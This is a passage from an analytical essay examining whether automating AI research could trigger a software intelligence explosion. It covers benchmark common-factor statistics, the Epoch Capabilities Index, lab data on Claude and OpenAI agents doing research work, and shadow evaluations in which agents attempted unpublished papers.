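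This simplification could make the forecast too low as well as too high. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would appear in the model only as a more efficient worker on that task. Tadepalli notes that he therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

### Experiments and the value of better researchers

Tadepalli's model uses compute to run AI researchers but not the experiments they design. He names experimental compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks missing from his analysis. Figures from his appendix allow a rough correction. If experimental compute counts as a research input with a weight of about two thirds, total inputs have been growing at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold. Even 0.80 is optimistic unless better algorithms increase effective experimental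 compute as much as they increase effective AI labour.

Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to help because they have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. They make this point in a post about their paper, and both are titled *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The argument is good if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but weaker if each new generation of AI needs larger ones. The data on four AI firms in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* are compatible with either case.

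If compute for experiments is scarce, the next round needs better research taste more than extra labour, as the AI Futures Project expects. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to an improvement. Doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the number of proposals, but the laboratory still runs 100 experiments. A researcher with better taste could raise the successes from five to ten with the same compute. Extra researchers with no better taste would help only if they improved the proposals before the experiments began, perhaps by finding errors in each other's plans or testing ideas on very small models.

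## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

If an AI system's abilities rise together, work on its coding or mathematics also improves its research judgement, so its research ability doesn't stall while its coding improves. The main evidence for this is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so one number per model predicts most of its scores fairly well. Statisticians call the dimension behind such a number a common factor.

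### Finding a common factor

Suppose five models take three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, where 1 means that the scores rise in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Principal component analysis* looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Here the best weights are equal, so the first component amounts to the average, and it accounts for 80% of the variation. Whenever K tests all correlate with each other at a positive r, the first component's share is

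share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

which in this case is 2.4/3. The other 20% comes from the different strengths of A, B and C, which all have the same average. *Factor analysis* is a related method that tries to explain only the variation that the tests share.

Among A, B and C alone, every correlation between abilities is −0.5, and the average no longer separates the models. The common factor existed only because D and E are better at everything. The table doesn't show why. One improvement may have raised all three abilities, or their developers may have worked on each ability separately.

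### The human g factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the method to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single hidden variable, *g*, to explain this. The first component of a set of human tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. *g* scores from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school results and job performance.

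None of this shows that people have a single mechanism for intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as something in the brain that makes the scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores could also correlate because different tests use some of the same mental processes. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests then share about 36 processes, and their scores correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component would account for about 64% of the variation, although the model contains no general ability. Practising one process would help only on the tests that use it.

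Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow as a child develops. This would better support the carry-over assumption, because gains in one ability would spread to others over time. But both explanations predict much the same correlations across people, so the correlations alone don't show that improving one ability improves another. Pupils with good marks in French tend to have good marks in maths, even though French lessons aren't expected to teach them algebra.

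### Common factors in language models

Early results on whether abilities rise together were mixed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that three factors, reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the scores better than one. They warned that a change to a model might improve one of these and impair another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports a general first component, a second that emphasizes mathematics and coding, and a third that mostly reflects programming. Within each family of models, these components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

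Later studies mostly find one large factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that contributed heavily to every test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer finds the largest factor of all.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
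|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component, 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | first component, 77% |

The higher percentages for language models don't show that they have more general intelligence than people. A small set of tests inflates the figure, since even five unrelated tests would give the first component at least 20%. The samples also differ, because Krakauer's 19 models run from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the first reasoning models. Comparing them is more like comparing toddlers with graduates than adults with each other. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of three factors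 and one factor partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

Krakauer's title refers to a fall in the common factor. On four tests, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group has just four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. When he instead adds models to a single pool in order of release, the share never drops below 90%. The newest models also score near the maximum on several tests, which leaves little variation to analyse.

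After he subtracts the common factor, seven of the ten correlations are negative and the average is −0.24, which he interprets as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces most of that average. Once you subtract a model's general level, its remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so with five tests the average correlation will be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition maths and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do school arithmetic and short programming tasks, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science have a correlation of −0.80.

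*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds a similar split with a different method. Most exam subjects lie close to a general direction of ability, but maths and physics, at both school and college level, depart from it most clearly. AI research is also quantitative, so a general score could predict ability in it less well than ability in history or law.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

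The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α at 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α from all the results together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It finds that the highest capability score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

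The index gives each model only one C, so it assumes a common factor. This assumption fits past scores well. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the benchmarks come from different categories, such as maths and coding. But it warns that comparing old and new models inflates these figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. D and E have this effect in the small table.

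Epoch also publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering. It rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether abilities rise at the same pace. They show only which models are unusually good at maths or software for their general level.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component accounts for about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores, with positive weights on all the benchmarks. A second component, which is only borderline significant, captures some of what the first leaves out. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".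 Epoch thinks this reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents.

Epoch then describes two worlds that could have produced the common factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers the companies' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat better evidence, but adds that such training might generalize well.

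Intelligence would carry over much more reliably in the deep world, because almost any successful round would produce the abilities the next one needs. In the contingent world, AI systems could still improve across the board, but they would have to work on each ability in turn, including abilities that nobody knows how to measure.

### Why the common factor is weak evidence for carry-over

Improving ability is what a system can do for its successor with compute held fixed, but the common factor comes partly from differences in compute. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the comprehension factor that Burnell and colleagues found correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, and size explains about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. More parameters and more training text tend to raise all scores together. A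 laboratory that relies on better software alone can't assume that its improvements will also raise all scores.

Krakauer's best evidence against this objection comes from removing the time trend. He compares each model's scores with those expected for its release date, and finds that models that beat the trend on one test also tend to beat it on the others. So the factor isn't just a result of newer models being bigger. But removing the trend doesn't correct for differences in budget between models released in the same month, which can be large.

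The choice of tests is another weakness. Benchmark questions have to be easy to score consistently, so the tables include many exam questions and programming problems but hardly any tests of choosing a research direction. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its large common factor partly as a flaw in current testing, since many of the benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Epoch would like to see whether an unusual new benchmark also follows the general factor, but outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model because they don't know what its developers put in the training data.

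A correlation between models can also break when somebody trains one ability on purpose, as a round of self-improvement might. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with one base model and one set of maths problems. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its own final answer was right. The table shows average scores on four tests in each group:

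| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" includes science, coding and planning, and "other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Both methods nearly doubled the maths score. But the model trained to imitate solutions lost more than half of its score on the other tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning improved on them. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in more than 20 publicly available models.

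The reinforcement learning result is evidence that gains can spread, because the training used only maths and the other scores also rose. It is more relevant to carry-over than any correlation between finished models, since the experiment changed one thing and measured the rest. The imitation result shows that gains don't always spread. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the maths scores, which were only four points apart.

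### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Huan and colleagues used only tests with right answers, but few questions of research taste have right answers. If maths training improves only the abilities that a program can check, it might do little for the judgement needed in later rounds of self-improvement.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this gap directly. They gave copies of a small model the same amount of reinforcement learning but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or from a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to score whole responses. They measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model judges responses to everyday requests.

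| Prompts and reward | Competition maths | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Several subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Several subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Maths training with a verifier raised a model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended tasks, from 4.3 to 29.9. A good deal carried over, but the gain was only 45% of the gain from training on chat. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended test, it was 71%. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, from several subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. This fits Ord's suspicion that progress may level off where no clean check exists.

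Transfer was much better in the other direction, from chat to maths and programming. Training on chat, without any reference answers, improved both about as much as maths training did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. The improvement required both the prompts and the reward. A reward model added only 4.4 points on maths prompts, where answers can differ little in quality, but 12.7 points on prompts from several subjects.

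For self-improvement, this suggests that a developer can train open-ended ability if it has a good judge. Such a judge is easy to build for chat responses, because people can read two replies and say which they prefer. It is harder to build for research directions, because it has to predict which direction will produce useful results, and people are often wrong about that. The experiment also differs greatly from AI research, since it used mostly 4-billion-parameter models and single replies. The reward model may share some preferences with the language model that did the final scoring. However, the gap persisted with larger models and other reward models, and after a correction for length and formatting.

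### Skills, efficiency and the case against one scale

An AI system might score highly on every benchmark and still not be intelligent. François Chollet, who denied in 2017 that general intelligence exists, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to acquire a wide range of skills efficiently. Ord explains that this makes intelligence capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, computing power and knowledge built in from the start. Suppose one system needs a thousand examples to reach 80% on a new kind of puzzle and another needs a million. Both get the same benchmark score, but on Chollet's view the first is far more intelligent.

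Given Chollet's distinction, the common factor may reflect skill rather than the ability to learn. A developer can raise a model's skill with enough training data, so models might improve on every benchmark without getting any better at learning. Ilić and Gignac therefore prefer to call their factor general *achievement*. They compare it to the knowledge that people accumulate, and find little evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar problems.

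The type of research determines whether the next round needs skills a system already has or the ability to learn new ones efficiently. Rewriting a training program to run faster relies on skills with millions of examples online. For a new kind of architecture, there are almost no examples and each experiment may take weeks, so a system that learns from few examples has an advantage. But a system that needs many examples could still do excellent research if its developer can produce enough practice problems, and AI companies have a lot of money to spend on them.

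Efficiency doesn't give a single scale either, because someone still has to decide how much each skill and each input counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any weighting of tasks would be arbitrary. Principal component analysis takes its weights from the data, but they only show what best separates the models and tests in the table, and a different collection would give different weights. Benchmark scores also can't supply the weights that matter for carry-over, such as the weights of one and two in the model of coding and judgement.

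Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that they have reached human-level general intelligence. At best, scores on those tests correlate with broader ability in humans. Similarly, a common factor among today's language models might not indicate broader ability in a system with a different design or training method, and recursive self-improvement may produce such systems. Their argument also weakens a common reason for dismissing AI, because if intelligence is strange, a system that makes silly mistakes may still be outstanding at AI research.

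### How the choice of scale changes the growth

Bostrom's rate equation depends on how far apart AI systems are in capability, as well as on their order. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, capability scores such as benchmark results may put systems in roughly the right order but stretch or squeeze the distances between them. Tests of people have the same problem.

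Ord shows how much can depend on the distances. Let A be a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and let B be its logarithm:

dA/dt = kA

B = log A, so dB/dt = k

When two measures track the same AI systems on the same dates, one can grow faster and faster while the other rises in a straight line. The Epoch index and METR's time horizon are an example. Epoch says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that rate still held, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the index would correspond to a sevenfold rise each year in the time horizon.

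Ord finds one result that holds when the scale changes. If two measures can only grow without limit together, then either both reach infinity by a given date or neither does. A weaker result, that growth is faster than exponential, can depend on the scale. For example, e^(t²) eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm is t², which grows more slowly than an exponential. So people who agree on every fact about a run of self-improvement could still disagree about whether it was an explosion.

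Some measures aren't similar in this sense. A narrow measure can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite, because the narrow one tracks progress in a single domain and the broad one includes others that have barely moved. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That can become infinite when reliability reaches 100%, which is impressive but not paradoxical. He thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work:

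| Chance of failure per hour | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 0% | 100% | infinite |

The time horizon grows about tenfold with each of the first two improvements, while success on one-hour tasks rises by 9 percentage points and then by 0.9. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable, at any length, on the kind of task METR tests, mostly routine professional work on a computer. It might still be poor at learning on the job or from a few examples, or at having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. A time horizon also measures how long a task the system can complete, not how fast it works, so even an infinite one wouldn't necessarily shorten the next round.

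## How far AI systems' general ability carries over into AI research

The first step in the argument is that general capability brings research ability. A high benchmark score or a long time horizon doesn't show that a system is a good AI researcher, and until recently people mostly had to argue from correlations between tests. There is now more direct evidence. Leading laboratories publish figures on how their own researchers use AI, and an outside team has given AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

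### The parts of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases:

- *Decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- *Design* research ideas and engineering plans.
- *Build* code and datasets.
- *Run* training, tests and hardware.
- *Analyse* experiments and models.
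- *Communicate* findings and decisions.

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the task while a person directs it closely. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

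Building and running experiments is much easier to check than deciding which ones to run, so developers can train and test AI on it more easily. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many ideas. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

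Others thought that skill at coding would get AI most of the way to automating AI research. One scientist at a leading company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample wasn't random, since 182 people received invitations and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or referrals. The results therefore show the range of opinion more reliably than how common each view is.

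### Longer tasks

By METR's measure, AI can now complete much longer software tasks than it could two years ago. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

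Between these models, there were about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. That isn't enough data to call it a slowdown, but these three models alone don't show the trend speeding up. METR also found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

The trend is good evidence that AI can handle longer pieces of engineering, but Epoch AI points out that the tasks behind it leave out much of research. Fine-tuning a small language model is different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. CORE-Bench, which Anthropic also cites, is similarly limited because it tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly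 always fifteen months later, but in every case someone else had chosen the question and designed the study.

### Writing code and running experiments

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

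Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. An agent that competently carries out a bad plan can therefore count as successful.

AI also does much of the work of keeping experiments running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Attendance fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments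 per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown.

Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, but doesn't estimate how much that person could speed it up in a month.

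This is real research ability and is useful for building the next model, but it speeds up only one step. If a project takes 100 days, including 30 spent waiting for training runs, making the runs 52 times as fast shortens it only to about 71 days. It is also unclear from the score whether Claude improved because it became more capable in general or because it had more practice at this type of problem.

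### Choosing experiments and next steps

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents chose the experiments themselves. The problem was how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Performance has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

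share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean a result of 65%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. However, the winning approach didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents could see each idea's score before trying another, so the experiment shows that they could search well when they had a good measure of success.

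To assess judgement in ordinary research, Anthropic also found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It gave Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

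Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers' choices could have been better, so a win rate of 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are poor. A model could make a better choice in 64 of those 100 cases but a worse one in 90 of the other 900, and do more harm than good overall. Anthropic says the comparison isn't like for like and treats it as a way to track models over time. The improvement of 13 percentage points is encouraging, but with 129 cases, each win rate has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points.

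### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The company drew on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

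The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because it counts only work that crosses the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If a quarter of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement would have moved it over. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. In the small version of Tadepalli's model with 100 researchers, completely automating 26% of tasks would raise research output by at most 83%, however much AI labour was available. Supervising Claude reduces that gain, and its help with the other tasks adds to it.

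Staff think they have gained more than this. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It is difficult to get calibrated answers to surveys like this, according to METR research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a 2026 assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

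OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people.

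The definition allows a lot of human help, and the agents still need help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a brief hint or a correction that saved the project, so this figure doesn't show how much the people contributed. The sample also includes only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If they mostly delegate what they expect to go well, the results are weak evidence about the rest of their work.

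OpenAI used Epoch AI's six phases to classify what its agents were doing. Agents did more of every type of work between January and August, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

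These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in looking advanced, and outsiders can't check most of them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also says that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast where automation will go. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes collecting other data, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of a laboratory's research budget goes on capital.

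### An open question with no score

The best independent test is small but direct. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent without showing it the paper, then asked the original authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

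One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, an AI model that makes predictions from tables of data, is becoming less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had about six days, $3,000 to run the model, and access to chips for experiments. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the original five-day deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no hints about the research.

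| | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so the engineering went much better than most of them expected.

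The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches. The agents ran into trouble when they tested them. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

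The agents had a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach, though both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewer's judgement was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

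The agents produced reasonable ideas but abandoned them on poor evidence. They also identified problems with their papers but didn't address the most important ones. This is closer to what the two dissenting interviewees expected than to the common view that ideas are the hard part. Research taste seems to include several skills, and producing a plausible first hypothesis may be the easiest of them.

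Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own methods. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. To check whether the choice of model or harness explained the results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. It found a better dataset but showed nearly all the same weaknesses, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. That makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation, though the team spent less time adapting OpenAI's harness.

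Here, as in Anthropic's supervision experiment, Claude agents worked for days on a research problem and designed their own experiments. They did very well when every attempt received a score and badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The problems differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that whether AI can do a piece of research depends at least as much on how easy the result is to check as on how long the work takes.

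### A separate ability, longer tasks or slow adoption

AI may be so much better at engineering than at research judgement for several reasons. Judgement could be a *separate ability* that improves less than coding as models become more capable. AI could also have good judgement on short tasks but not yet be able to sustain it through *longer tasks*. Or *slow adoption* may be holding current models back, because people haven't learned to delegate research to them or built the right tools.

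| Explanation | Short tasks that need judgement | Same model with better tools | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ability | AI does them badly | Small gains | Judgement lags until someone trains it |
| Longer tasks | AI does them well | Some gains | The gap closes as time horizons grow |
| Slow adoption | AI does them well when asked | Large gains | The gap can close before a new model arrives |

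If task length is the obstacle, we can make a rough forecast. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, five doublings from a time horizon of 16 hours. At one doubling every four months from April 2026, AI would succeed at projects of this length about half the time by the end of 2027. Some failures in the shadow evaluations do look like problems of length. The agents lost track of the deadline and increasingly ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start.

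The worst mistakes came early, however. The agents committed to weak approaches within the first five to fourteen hours, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have led to better papers. In their pilot runs, which used the same model without extended reasoning, the literature reviews and writing were much worse, but the main failures were the same. Extra reasoning thus improved the parts of the work that AI already did fairly well but did not fix the weakest part, which fits the idea of a separate ability.

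Slow adoption probably explains some of the laboratories' figures. Use of agents at OpenAI rose sharply within a few months, and researchers may keep high-level planning for themselves because they enjoy it or don't trust agents with it. So the fact that planning makes up a tiny share of agents' output doesn't prove that agents would plan badly. But slow adoption doesn't explain the shadow evaluations well, because the agents had full control of the project. Better tools might have helped, but when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to improve the harness after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and fixed none of the fundamental problems.

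The evidence so far therefore favours a partly separate ability, but it comes mostly from a handful of runs. A separate ability can still improve, and Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests that judgement is improving, though it isn't clear how fast. Anthropic argues that research taste may turn out like explaining jokes, which AI systems failed at for a time and then got good at. In the model of coding and judgement, the loop kept growing even when only a tenth of the gains went to judgement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, and a series of accepted papers would be strong evidence against a lasting gap.

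### What a gap in judgement would cost

How much the gap matters depends on how much of AI progress needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. It says that in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended, so their results could be right but reveal little about the speed of progress.

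Anthropic says its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste. People could spend most of their time setting directions, a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude does the rest. If setting directions is 5% of the work, people who hand over the other 95% can direct twenty times as many projects. That would be a large speed-up before full automation, and METR is right to criticize arguments that overlook this possibility.

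But a gain of this kind happens only once, as with the half-automated laboratory in Tadepalli's model. Further acceleration would have to come from AI setting some of the research directions, from better choices of direction, or from each project achieving more. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Twenty times as many projects would also need far more compute, unless each experiment needed much less. Claude's results on the training-code task suggest that it could help reduce the compute experiments need, at least for small models.

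## Whether systems that score higher are better at improving themselves

An AI system could do research tasks well and still be poor at improving itself. The most direct test is to let a system change itself over several rounds and see how its descendants perform. Researchers have run small experiments like this since 2023, mostly with coding agents. They usually leave the language model unchanged and let the agent rewrite its own harness, because the harness is ordinary code and easy to change.

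### The Self-Taught Optimizer

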